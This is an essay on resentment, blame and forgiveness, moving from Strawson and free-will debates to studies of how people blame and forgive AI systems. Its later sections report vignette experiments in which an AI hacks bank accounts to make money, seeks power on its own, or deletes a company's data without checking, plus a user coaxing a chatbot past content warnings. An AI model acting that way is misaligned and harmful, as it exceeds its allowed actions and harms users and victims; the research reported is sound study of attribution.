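Allais thinks it is possible to forgive the dead, as do Garrard and McNaughton, and they seem to be right. The woman can't tell the man that she forgives him or rebuild their friendship. But she can stop judging ten years of friendship by its last week, and this changes her view of him as well as her mood. His death is not really the obstacle on a conditional account either, which holds that forgiveness must wait for repentance. If she found an unposted letter of apology in his flat, even someone who accepts that account could allow that she might now forgive him.

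### Forgiveness without belief in free will

Suppose the woman reads Derk Pereboom and comes to believe that nobody deserves blame for anything. When her friend asks for forgiveness, it isn't clear what she should say. If she thinks that her resentment was never fitting, she has discovered that she was mistaken and has nothing to forgive, just as if she had learned that he was in hospital.

Part of Strawson's exchange could survive. Her friend can still repudiate his attitude and mean it, and she can accept this and agree to go on as before. But he can no longer admit that her resentment would be proper, because on her new view it wouldn't be. Allais notes that Pereboom offers substitutes of this kind for other reactive attitudes, such as sadness at having done wrong in place of guilt, but she thinks these are different attitudes with different content. A substitute for forgiveness would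 likewise be a way to mend a friendship without thinking that one person is giving up a complaint the other deserved.

How much the woman loses depends on what she thought resentment involved. Hieronymi thinks resentment is only a protest and need not include a wish that the offender suffer. If Hieronymi is right, a sceptic who denies that anyone deserves to suffer can still accept an apology and forgive.

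On Allais's account, doubts about free will are a more serious threat to forgiveness. She argues that the woman can see her friend as better than his action only if she sees him as able to make choices that his beliefs, desires and inclinations do not determine. If his mental make-up simply caused him to stay in bed, Allais thinks judging him for it would be too much like judging a clock by its workings. She cites Galen Strawson, the philosopher's son, who argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for their mental make-up and so nobody is responsible for what it leads them to do. Someone who agrees with him and rejects Allais's Kantian alternative could not forgive in her sense.

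A compatibilist can answer that the man, unlike a clock, understood his friend's complaint, saw that it was justified and came to her door that evening to say so. This difference remains whether or not earlier causes determined everything he did.

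## How perceived agency shapes resentment, blame and forgiveness

A man comes home to find water dripping through his kitchen ceiling. He is angry with the woman upstairs before he reaches her door, and how angry depends on what he believes about her. He may believe that she caused the flood by letting her bath overflow, or even that she intended it because he had complained about her music. If he thinks it was an accident, he may still believe that she foresaw it when she left the tap running, was in control of herself at the time, or could have prevented it by staying in the room.

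All of these beliefs are about her agency. Some are about what she did that evening, and others are about perceived agency in the narrower sense, meaning the capacities to intend, plan, choose and control oneself that an observer attributes to someone, rightly or wrongly.

If a man believes a woman flooded his home on purpose, he may resent her whether or not his belief is true, but whether his resentment is fitting depends on what she did. If a pipe burst while she was at work, he is just as angry, but nobody wronged him. If she flooded his home on purpose and he blames the pipe, resentment would be fitting even though he feels none. An experiment can show that people are angrier when they think someone hurt them deliberately, but it cannot show that their anger is fitting.

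### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, studied which mental capacities people attribute to different beings. Visitors to a website compared thirteen characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a five-year-old girl, adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot. Each survey covered one question, such as which character was more likely to be able to feel pain. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, which covered eighteen capacities and six personal judgements about the characters.

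The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, and found two groups. They called one "experience", which includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and the other "agency", which consists of self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high on agency but low on experience.

For one of the personal judgements, respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment if each had caused someone's death. Their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). When they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26).

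This resembles Strawson's account of exemptions, since people may care deeply about a baby's pain without demanding anything of the baby. But the study compared very different beings, and the differences between a frog and a woman may not explain why someone resents one adult more than another. Morality is also one of the capacities that make up agency, so characters with more agency unsurprisingly seemed to deserve punishment more. Psychologists still dispute how many dimensions mind perception has, though *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023) again found two in ratings by 181 participants.

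People can blame someone more when they perceive less agency in them. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 people play a money game with a human partner, and also with a robot and a computer. The researchers arranged for players to win less than they expected, without making it clear whose choices were at fault. Players who came to see the human partner as having less agency than they had thought were more likely to name her as the cause, and therefore to hold her responsible. The researchers had predicted this because a partner who does worse than expected makes a bad impression.

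### From harm to blame

The man on the stairs is not wondering whether his neighbour can plan or control herself in general. He wants to know what she did. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe how observers get from a bad event to a judgement of blame. They call their account the Path Model, though in an earlier chapter Malle and colleagues (2012) called it a "step model of blame", because each step builds on the one before:

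1. The observer notices that something has happened that violates a norm.
2. He asks whether a person caused it. If nobody did, he may be angry or sad, but he has no one to blame.
3. If somebody did, he asks whether she did it intentionally.
4. If she did, he considers her reasons. Good reasons reduce the blame and bad ones increase it.
5. If she did not, he asks whether she should have prevented it, and then whether she could have.

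Observers can skip steps when they already know the answers. Anyone who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday knows at once that he didn't do it on purpose and that he should have remembered.

Guglielmo and Malle tested the order of the steps by giving people brief descriptions of bad events and letting them ask whatever they wanted before deciding who or what was to blame. People who knew only that something bad had happened asked mainly whether someone had caused it. Those who knew someone had caused it asked mainly about intention, and those who knew it was intentional asked about reasons. In a second version, the researchers offered different kinds of information, and people were quickest to accept the kind the model predicted, even with only two seconds to decide.

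Monroe and Malle tested what happens when an observer has to reconsider whether an act was intentional. They told participants, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. Participants revised their judgement more slowly if they then learned his reasons, which implied that he had meant to do it, than if they learned whether he could have prevented it.

Strawson's pleas are answers to the questions in this sequence. "He was pushed" and "He didn't know" show that the agent did not injure anyone intentionally, while "It was the only way" gives a good reason for an intentional act. The fifth step also covers the friend who forgot to post the job application. He intended no harm, but he could and should have remembered. This favours Clarke's view that blame can fit a lapse that shows no lack of concern.

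The model also bears on the ability to do otherwise. In the model, observers ask whether someone could have prevented a harm mainly when they think the harm was unintentional. When they think it was intentional, they ask why the person did it. On this account, the woman whose car was in the ditch would want to know why the farmer refused, and would not first check whether he could have agreed. This fits Strawson and Frankfurt's view that resentment depends on why someone acted. But an incompatibilist can reply that people assume an intentional wrongdoer could have refrained, and so don't ask.

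Blame in these experiments also differs somewhat from resentment. Malle and colleagues regard blame as a judgement that people must be able to justify, whereas someone can be angry without knowing why. They put resentment closer to blame than to mere anger, which agrees with Strawson. Still, a participant who rates how much blame Eric deserves probably doesn't resent him.

### Pain that someone intends

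Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, came closer to the injured party's point of view by giving people electric shocks. Each participant believed that a partner in the next room was choosing whether the participant would compare musical tones or receive a shock and rate its discomfort. In the intentional condition, the partner, who was really working for the researchers, chose the shock. In the unintentional condition, the partner chose the tones, but participants received a shock anyway and knew this was because the researchers had secretly switched the tasks.

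Among the 43 participants whose results the researchers kept, those who thought the partner had chosen the shocks rated them as more painful, averaging 3.62 on a seven-point scale against 3.00 for the others. The researchers had set the voltage for each person in the same way. People in the unintentional condition got used to the shocks over time, while those in the intentional condition did not.

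Strawson supposed that having your hand trodden on might hurt just as much whether the other person was careless, malicious or trying to help. This experiment suggests that malice can make the pain itself worse, but the difference was modest and the study was small. It compared a partner who chose the shock with one who had tried to choose something else, and didn't include a partner who didn't care which task came up. It therefore couldn't show whether indifference also makes pain worse, as it should if Strawson is right about what people mind.

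### When the wish to blame comes first

The step model implies that people blame someone because of what they believe she did. The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that the desire to blame often shapes those beliefs. On his account, as Malle and colleagues describe it, an observer who reacts badly to a person or an outcome wants to blame someone, and this desire distorts his view of what she caused, intended or could control.

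In Alicke's best-known experiment, published in 1992, a man causes a car accident while speeding home. Some participants read that he wanted to hide cocaine, and others that he wanted to hide a present for his parents. Those who read about the cocaine judged him more responsible for causing the accident. In later experiments, Alicke and Ethan Zell found that people blamed a dislikeable man more than a likeable one for accidentally hitting a cyclist with his car.

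Malle and colleagues answer that the participants may have drawn sensible conclusions from little information. Someone hiding cocaine may well drive faster and less carefully than someone hiding a present. They also cite a study by Janice Nadler in which a person's character affected blame when participants judged only one person, but not when they compared a good character with a bad one. Monroe and Malle tested directly for a desire to blame by giving people new information after their first judgement. Someone who wants to blame should accept bad news about the offender more readily than good news. In four studies, participants adjusted their judgements by about the same amount for good news as for bad.

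The severity of the outcome also seems to matter less than one might expect. Malle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which severity had an average correlation of only 0.17 with blame and 0.08 with judgements of responsibility. Of the two drivers who glanced at their phones, we would therefore expect observers to blame the one who hit a cyclist only somewhat more, though the cyclist may judge differently.

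These replies weaken Alicke's case, but Malle and colleagues are defending a rival theory, and other evidence supports Alicke. Clark and colleagues, in *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?*, found that the free will people attributed to immoral actions depended mainly on their outrage, their desire to punish and how serious they thought the crime was. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, proposes that blame and judgments of cause influence each other, so an observer may go back and forth between them. The man with the wet ceiling, for example, might think of the tap because he is angry, get angrier because he thinks of it, and be sure by the time she opens the door that she did it on purpose.

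Even a reasonable inference can be wrong about a particular person. The man hiding cocaine may have been driving no faster than the man with the present. If so, the extra resentment toward him is misplaced, even if it was sensible to suspect him.

### Prejudice about agency

Prejudice can lead observers to judge whether an act was intentional before considering the evidence. Malle and colleagues call such assumptions "preset values", and one of their examples is the belief that a rival group always harms one's own group on purpose. Someone who believes this will see malice in a rival's clumsy remark and resent a speaker who meant no harm.

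People can also attribute too much agency to victims. Malle and colleagues report that people who see rape as a sexual act rather than as violence think the victim played a larger part in causing it. In another study they cite, people who dwelt on what a rape victim might have done differently thought she could more easily have prevented the rape, and blamed her more. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, discuss such blame as a possible exception to standard models. It is also a reason to be careful with the word "could". A woman could have taken a different road home in the sense that it was open to her, but this has no bearing on whether she did anything wrong or on the quality of her attacker's will.

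Other prejudices lead people to see less agency in someone than he has. Suppose a man with a learning disability deliberately spoils a colleague's work because he is jealous of her promotion. Their manager thinks of him as sweet and childlike, so she moves him to another desk and never mentions what he did. She may feel that she is being kind, but if he understood what he was doing, resentment would be fitting, and she has treated him as someone whose spite doesn't matter. The same prejudice will probably lead people to dismiss his own complaints, much as the doctor recorded the anger of the woman with schizophrenia as a symptom. The results of Gray and colleagues suggest why such a prejudice can look benign, since people may still care about someone's pain when they no longer see him as responsible for anything.

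### Blame in a determined world

Incompatibilists often say that ordinary people agree with them, while compatibilists, as the philosopher Scott Kimbrough notes, claim that they are the ones who represent common sense. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked people about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions, whereas in Universe B human decisions are an exception. About 90 per cent of participants thought that our own universe is more like B, according to *Instincts Regarding Determinism and Moral Responsibility*, a Paths of Love blog post about the study.

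Some participants then answered an abstract question about whether anyone in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for what they do, and most said no. Others read about a particular man in Universe A who murders his family, and most of them said he was fully responsible. As Knobe acknowledges, the two answers contradict each other, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, the murderer can't be either.

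One explanation is that horror at the murder distorts people's judgement, and the abstract answer shows what they really believe. Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010) explain that the abstract question was meant to avoid such distortion. If this explanation is right, the survey supports the incompatibilist, and the vivid case is another example of the wish to blame overriding the evidence. But people may equally understand responsibility best when they consider a concrete wrong, and less well when the question is about a universe. Strawson would presumably have preferred this second explanation, since he thought philosophers went wrong by starting too far from the people involved.

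Later research makes the first explanation less convincing. In *Moral responsibility and free will*, Feltz and Cova (2014) combined the available studies on how much emotion affects these judgements and concluded that beliefs about free will are "largely robust to emotional reactions". Something other than horror must therefore account for much of the difference between the two questions. Personality may play some part. Another meta-analysis, *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, found that extraverts tended to give more compatibilist answers, but when the questions were unemotional, the link was too weak (0.09) to distinguish from chance. Bear and Knobe (2015) describe the results of this research as a whole as mixed, with answers varying by context and motive.

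The description of Universe A may also mislead people. Participants who read that earlier events completely cause a man's decision might conclude that his thinking made no difference and that he would have killed his family whatever he wanted. Determinism doesn't imply this, because his wants and his thinking are among the causes. Participants who deny that he is responsible for this reason agree with compatibilists, who also think a person isn't responsible if his wants and thinking have no effect on what he does.

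So neither side can claim that common sense clearly supports it. Many people blamed a murderer even after reading that something had determined his choice. This is evidence against the simple incompatibilist view that everyone who blames a murderer relies on the belief that nothing determined his choice, but it doesn't show that these people were right to blame him.

*Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* gives more direct support to Strawson's prediction that belief in determinism would not end resentment. This meta-analysis covers 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in which researchers tried to weaken people's belief in free will. The experiments did weaken it, and they increased belief in determinism, but the meta-analysis found no evidence of further effects. However, temporarily weakening someone's belief in free will is different from convincing them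 of determinism, and Strawson was asking about real conviction.

### Intent, apology and forgiveness

Perceived agency continues to matter when people decide whether to forgive. Fehr, Gelfand and Nag (2010), in *The Road to Forgiveness*, combined 175 studies with 26,006 participants in all, each about one victim's forgiveness of one offender. These were among the strongest correlations with forgiveness:

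| Factor | Average correlation with forgiveness |
|---|---|
| The victim's empathy for the offender | 0.51 |
| The offender's intent to harm | −0.49 |
| An apology | 0.42 |
| The victim's anger | −0.41 |

Victims' age and gender made almost no difference, and the circumstances of the offence mattered more than the victim's personality.

The correlation between intent and forgiveness is hard to interpret because each may influence the other. A victim may forgive more easily because she thinks the offender meant no harm, but she may also take a kinder view of his intentions because she has forgiven him. Some of the correlation may also be between intent and what Strawson calls excuse. If a woman tells a researcher that she has forgiven her friend because she has decided he never meant to hurt her, she may only have excused him in Strawson's sense.

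The result for apology is easier to connect with Strawson, who thought that forgiving someone involves accepting that he has repudiated his earlier attitude. *Revisiting the Power of Apology* (2025), a conference abstract from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), describes a later meta-analysis of 87 articles. Apologies were again associated with more forgiveness, and with less aggression and revenge. Because some of the studies were experiments, the abstract concludes that apologies help cause forgiveness. The size of the effect depended partly on the relationship between the person apologizing and the person wronged. These findings do not decide between Hieronymi and Allais, since apologies would make forgiveness more common on either account.

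An apology can only do this if the victim believes it, and victims may be poor judges of what offenders feel. Adams's *Impediments to forgiveness* reports five studies in which victims underestimated how much the people who wronged them wanted forgiveness. The man who stayed in bed could now be lying awake with remorse while his friend, who was right about his will that morning, wrongly assumes he has forgotten her interview.

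### Resentment that outlasts its grounds

Suppose instead that he was unconscious in hospital. His friend fully believes this, but a week later she still feels a flash of resentment when he mentions her interview. Her resentment doesn't fit the facts, but whether she is irrational to feel it is a separate question.

Her judgement of him may have changed at once. When Monroe and Malle gave participants new information about an offender, their revised blame ratings averaged the same as those of people who had known everything from the start. Feelings seem to change more slowly. Researchers on forgiveness distinguish the decision to treat an offender as someone of value, which a person can make in a moment, from the gradual replacement of resentment by warmer feelings (John Templeton Foundation, 2020). Accepting an excuse is different from forgiving, but feelings may well lag in the same way.

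A week of such flashes is no more irrational than trembling for some minutes after a near miss on the road. The woman has drawn no false conclusion, and she can't switch the feeling off. She would be irrational if she treated her anger as evidence that he had done something wrong. She would also be at fault if she took it out on him, for instance by being cold to him at his bedside. And if she prolongs it by going over that morning every night, she is partly responsible for how long it lasts.

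Malle and colleagues suggest that even a justified action may leave an observer with a "twinge" of disapproval, because people normally condemn actions of that kind. The man whose finger the hiker broke while saving a child might feel this whenever he sees her, even though he would have told her to do it. His twinge would be closer to regret that anyone had to tread on him than to a complaint about her.

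Lingering resentment can also be a sign that the excuse doesn't cover everything. Perhaps the woman's friend woke up at noon with his phone beside him and didn't ring her until the next day. Then she has a real complaint, though a smaller one than she started with. But she might also be looking for a complaint to justify a feeling she already has, as Alicke would suspect. She could find out by asking him why he didn't ring. If he says the nurses had taken his phone and she immediately thinks of something else he should have done, she is probably looking for a reason to stay resentful.

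## How people resent, blame and forgive AI systems

The woman can test her lingering resentment by asking her friend why he didn't ring. Chloe, a married woman in her forties, did something similar when a chatbot's disparaging remark hurt her. She asked it whether it really looked at her that way. She could have pressed a button to replace the remark with another, but she didn't want to because, she explained, "I feel I speak with someone there."

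For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, de Ruiter (2026) interviewed eleven people, including one given the pseudonym Chloe, about their AI companions, which are chatbots they regard as friends or partners. Six used Replika, a companion app, and five used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. Eight called the relationship romantic and three called it a friendship. De Ruiter interviewed each person twice in 2025, three to eight weeks apart.

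### Switching between attitudes

Chloe at first saw her AI companion as a tool. She fell in love with it without meaning to, and she still says "I know it's an algorithm, I know how it works". In the same answer, she calls it both "it" and "him". When it hurt her, she argued with it, as people do when they take the participant attitude.

For other users, a conflict has the opposite effect. One woman gets angry when her companion tells her something untrue. She then reminds herself that its main goal is to strengthen their relationship, and gives it leeway she wouldn't give a human. If she forgets this and gets upset, she considers that her own problem. She has moved from the participant attitude to the objective one, but she may be angry again the next time. Strawson thought people could not keep up the objective attitude towards normal adults for long, but these users seem unable to keep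 up either attitude towards their companions.

Users also report guilt. Chloe once coaxed her AI companion into an erotic conversation while the app displayed warnings about the content. The next morning she felt that she had exploited it, and she apologised for "pushing your boundaries". A man feels guilty when he falls asleep before telling his companion about his day. A student feels guilty for ordering ChatGPT to summarise articles without thanking it, but thanking it would use up one of her limited messages. She tells herself that ChatGPT won't feel bad, and then that it "really won't feel that bad".

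De Ruiter considers two ways of explaining this guilt away. One is that users worry that they may be becoming rude people if they are rude to a machine. This fits some of what the student says, but Chloe apologised to her companion for what she had done to it. The other explanation is that users are playing along with a fictional character. This does not easily explain the man who falls asleep, because readers do not normally feel that they owe a character in a novel their company in the evening.

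Gratitude came up much less often, perhaps because people who pay for a service feel entitled to what it gives them. One woman told her companion, "You're here to make me happy," and another said she likes having everything on her own terms.

### Forgiving a companion for forgetting

Sabrina, who has a romantic relationship with ChatGPT, says she is "more forgiving" when it forgets something than when her husband does. If her husband forgets what she told him, she concludes that he wasn't listening or wasn't interested enough to remember, whereas she knows ChatGPT forgets because she has started a new conversation and OpenAI did not design it to carry everything over.

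As de Ruiter points out, this is closer to absolving than to forgiving. Sabrina doesn't think ChatGPT has wronged her, so she has no complaint to give up, just as the daughter had none against her father with dementia. She could forgive her husband, but she finds that harder because she thinks his forgetting shows how little he cared. Her leniency towards ChatGPT covers only its memory, so she could still feel hurt if it insulted her.

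These interviews show that people can react this way even when they know they are dealing with software, but not how common such reactions are. De Ruiter recruited mainly through online groups for users of AI companions and accepted only people who considered their companion important. Some participants took part because they wanted others to hear about their good experiences. The interviewer also asked directly whether they ever felt guilty towards their companion, which may have led some to describe a vague unease as guilt.

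### A harmless request and a harmful method

Researchers learn less about any one person from experiments with invented stories, but they can change a single detail and see whether people's answers change. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave 50 people in Britain and the United States a story in which a user with no illegal intent asks an AI system to make money, and the AI hacks into bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45 on a scale from 0 to 100.

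In two further experiments, each with about 160 people, participants read one story each. The stories differed in who chose what. In some, the AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out.

| Story | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts. | 47 | 87 |
| A user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack accounts. | 74 | 50 |
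| The AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks accounts to get money. | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells a person to make money by hacking accounts. | 57 | 87 |
| The AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack accounts. | 26 | 94 |

The first two rows suggest that people blame an AI more when it has more autonomy, meaning more freedom to choose what it does. But the user also wants the theft in the first story, whereas in the second he has no idea that it will happen. Participants may have blamed the AI less in the first story because a guilty human was giving it orders. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a story in which the AI only follows orders and the user means no harm. For example, he might tell it to empty an account he wrongly believes is his.

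The third row also counts against the simple view that blame rises with autonomy. The AI in that row chose both its goal and its method, but participants blamed it no more than the AI that chose only its method.

Participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. A person who hacked accounts on an AI's orders received a blame rating of 87, while an AI that did so on a person's orders received 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an order and an AI as more or less compelled to follow it. Even when the choice to hack was the hacker's own, participants blamed the AI less (74) than the human (94).

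Blame for the user also depended on how the story described the AI. In another experiment, the AI consisted of two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user who had innocently asked for money received a blame rating of 28 instead of 50, although he had done nothing different. Participants seem to have spread the blame over whoever the story named, even though they rated each party separately and did not have to divide a fixed total. All these stories are about bank theft, so the pattern may not hold for other harms.

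### Earlier results and what has changed

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), people blamed a machine less than a human for the same decision. The 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who managed potato fields and used a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that made its own decisions, and Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. The fertiliser either made many people ill in a dry season or harmed nobody because heavy rain diluted it.

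Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Participants blamed him much more if he did, whether he was a human, a company or a robot. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They even blamed the robot that knew about the pollution slightly less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once someone has been hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible.

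Carro and Lagnado's results confirm that people blame a machine less than a human for the same choice, at least in this type of story. The odd result about harm is less secure, because the difference only just reached statistical significance and Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found the opposite. In their stories, a hospital's AI system classifies a patient with symptoms of a heart attack or kidney failure as non-urgent. Participants blamed the AI slightly more when the patient died than when she received medicine in time.

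Studies of self-driving cars have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more than humans. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite one in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Whether people blame machines more seems to depend on what the machine does and whom they compare it with.

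Lima and colleagues ran three studies with 1,153 people in total, asking them to rate blame for the AI, its developer and the organisation using it. In one study, a company's AI rejected a woman's job application. In different versions, the AI gave no explanation, said she lacked experience, or said it rejected her because she was a woman. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but made almost no difference to blame for the AI. Across the three studies, blame for the AI depended mainly on whether participants thought it was possible to blame a machine. Those who wrote comments such as "blame cannot be assigned to software" gave it almost none, while those who stressed the machine's part in the decision blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans.

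A statistical model that included these comments accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with only 3 per cent without them. The higher figure is less informative than it seems because participants wrote the comments to justify their ratings, so a comment could simply repeat the opinion given in the rating. For example, someone might give a machine no blame and then write that nobody can blame software.

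Later research supports the finding that people disagree about whether a machine can be at fault, as the mock jurors below did. But Carro and Lagnado found that blame also depends on the machine's part in events. Lima and colleagues had tried to make their AI seem more autonomous by telling some participants that it had learned without explicit rules, but this hardly changed how participants saw it. Carro and Lagnado instead described what the AI chose to do, and this changed how much participants blamed it a good deal.

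### When the AI cannot take a share

A court in the United States cannot find an AI system at fault, because AI systems are not legal persons. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know what jurors do with an AI's share of the fault when they blame it. They recruited 199 Americans online, taught them a simplified legal test of fault and gave each participant two of four stories about accidental harm. In one story, an AI deletes business data from a shared server after the victim has ignored two emails advising him to make backups.

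Participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

Of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. One of them gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35 per cent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

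In a story about a leaked manuscript, one participant gave the victim 10 per cent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. The participant then redistributed the AI's share, raising the victim to 25 and the user to 45 but lowering the company to 30. If the company should answer for its product, it should have taken over the AI's share and ended up with 55 per cent.

Of the 97 responses that had given the AI some fault, 71 moved at least part of its share to the victim, the user or both. That count would include anyone who simply kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions, since this also raises the victim's percentage. When the researchers allowed for this, the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 responses.

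This could cost a real victim money, because American courts generally reduce compensation according to the victim's share of the fault. But the same people divided the fault both times, and no comparison group divided it twice with the AI still included, so participants may have changed some of their answers anyway. They also worked alone, whereas real jurors have to discuss a case and agree.

The study found little sign that people blame an AI because they see a mind in it. Participants rated how much agency and experience they attributed to the AI systems they use. These ratings had correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 with how much they faulted the AI in the stories, too weak to distinguish from zero. However, people may see their own chatbot differently from how they imagine an AI that deletes a company's files.

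### Robots as partners

Perceived mind seemed to matter more in the money game that Kawai and colleagues ran with human, robot and computer partners. In each of ten rounds, both sides chose either to ask for more money or to give it up to the other. The robot nodded and promised to do its best, but the researchers had set all three partners' choices to a random mix. They also gave players a false average of 500 yen to compare their winnings with.

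Players who thought the robot had more agency were less likely to name it as the cause of their poor winnings. Those who thought it had more experience, meaning the capacity to feel, held it more responsible. Neither link appeared for the computer. The researchers had expected both links, reasoning that people doubt that an intelligent robot made the mistake, and that a robot with feelings may seem to have acted from a motive.

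This seems to conflict with research in which people blame autonomous machines more. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes a study by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous robot almost as much as a human. Both results may be true, because in the game nobody could tell whose choices were to blame. People may suspect a capable partner less when they don't know who made a mistake, but may hold that partner more responsible when they know it made the mistake.

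That is a guess, and the evidence from the game is thin. All the players were Japanese and in their twenties, and a correlation cannot show that seeing feelings in the robot made them hold it responsible. The researchers also removed links from their statistical models to improve the fit, so the results need testing on new players. On average, players held the human, the robot and the computer about equally responsible.

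Designers often try to make up for a robot's mistakes by having it apologise. Stedtler and Leventi report that people prefer a robot that blames itself after a mistake to one that blames them or the whole team. But people can like a robot without trusting it again, as when a warehouse worker finds a robot's apology charming but still checks every box it packs. To find out whether apologies repair trust, researchers would have to see whether she stops checking the boxes.

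The apparent gender of a machine can also affect how people respond to its apology. Stedtler and Leventi describe a study by Mahmood and Huang in which men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices. Stedtler and Leventi worry that such machines reinforce the expectation that women will placate others, and that people may carry habits they learn with robots into their relationships with each other. If so, some of an apology's appeal comes from hearing deference in a woman's voice, and has little to do with forgiveness.

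### What a blame rating measures

When participants give an AI 74 out of 100 for blame, they may mean only that it caused the harm, just as people blame fog for a delayed flight without resenting the fog. They may instead be speaking loosely, like someone who says her printer hates her, or they may be angry with the AI.

People probably blame AI systems partly because they judge that the systems caused the harm. Some participants in the studies by Lima and colleagues justified blaming the AI with remarks such as "the AI made the judgment", which describes only what the AI did. But causation doesn't seem to fully explain blame. When the AI in Carro and Lagnado's experiment hacked accounts on a user's orders, participants gave it 62 for causing the losses and only 47 for blame, while they gave the user 82 for cause and 87 for blame. Their blame ratings may also reflect who was free to choose.

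Stuart and Kneer tested whether people speak figuratively about what a robot knows. They asked participants how far they agreed that the robot knew about the pollution, that it "knew" in quotation marks, that it had information about it, and that it was aware of it. If people thought that a robot knows things only figuratively, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot, but they didn't. However, anyone who knows something also has information about it, so participants could agree with all four statements whatever they meant by "knew". The test also left open whether they meant "blame" literally.

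None of these experiments asked people whether they felt resentment. Lima and colleagues call their participants' ratings "reactive attitudes", but they deliberately let each person decide what blame means. The mock jurors applied a legal test. Most participants read about harm to someone else, so they could have felt indignation at most. The players in the money game had a grievance of their own, but the researchers asked them only about cause and responsibility.

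Resentment and indignation respond to the attitude behind an action, so if blame ratings expressed them, the ratings should rise when an AI seems to show contempt. An AI that rejects Taylor because she is a woman comes close to showing contempt, yet participants hardly blamed it more for this, though they did blame the developer and the company more. The AI that stole to gain power also got the same blame as the one that stole to carry out a user's request. With humans, worse reasons generally increase blame. Participants seem to have cared whether the AI knew what it was doing and chose to do it, but much less about why. This looks more like working out where something went wrong than resenting someone. The evidence is not decisive, because participants may have attributed the sexist reason to the developer rather than the AI.

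Chloe, by contrast, was angry about what her companion's remark seemed to show about how it saw her, and she asked it about that. It had not cost her any money or lost any of her files. Her anger is weak evidence of how most people treat chatbots, but it is closer to resentment than anything the rating scales recorded.

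## Whether an AI system can be a fitting target of resentment

Chloe's anger fits only if her companion's remark really showed disregard for her. Several philosophers think that no chatbot's remark could, and that resenting one is a mistake about what sort of thing it is, like resenting a table after walking into it. Their argument extends Strawson's account of exemptions to machines:

1. Resentment fits only a target that can show ill will or disregard and can understand the demand for regard.
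2. Present AI systems cannot show ill will or disregard.
3. Present AI systems cannot understand the demand for regard.
4. So resentment never fits a present AI system, and people should take the objective attitude towards it.

Someone who accepts the first premise needs only one of the next two to conclude that resentment doesn't fit an AI system. But a system might pass one test and fail the other. The husband who emptied his wife's account, for example, seemed to show disregard for her even if he could not understand her complaint.

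The advice to take the objective attitude is incomplete. In *Rage Against the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes feeling manipulated by LinkedIn's notifications and loving a word puzzle in the *New York Times* app. Cargile Williams thinks that such reactions go beyond fear, pity and management, but that they don't make the machine responsible, because people can't reason with it about what each may expect of the other. Cargile Williams suggests a third stance between Strawson's participant and objective attitudes. This seems right about the puzzle, since people also love well-made bridges without managing or thanking them. The third stance doesn't help with Chloe's case, because she thought that her companion had slighted her.

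### The case for exemption

*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (Tollon, 2022) takes three senses of responsibility from David Shoemaker and argues that AI systems are not responsible in any of them.

An action is attributable to someone if it reflects what he cares about. Tollon says that existing AI systems care about nothing, and that any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them.

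Someone is answerable for an action if it reflects their judgement. A doctor who acts on a diagnostic program's output can justify the treatment, but according to Tollon, the program can give only a technical explanation of how it reached that output.

Accountability is the sense of responsibility that goes with resentment. Tollon holds that resentment responds to poor regard, and that regard is the ability to take other people's interests into account. He argues that existing AI systems can't weigh interests, so they can't show poor regard, and that they also can't take up the point of view of the people they harm.

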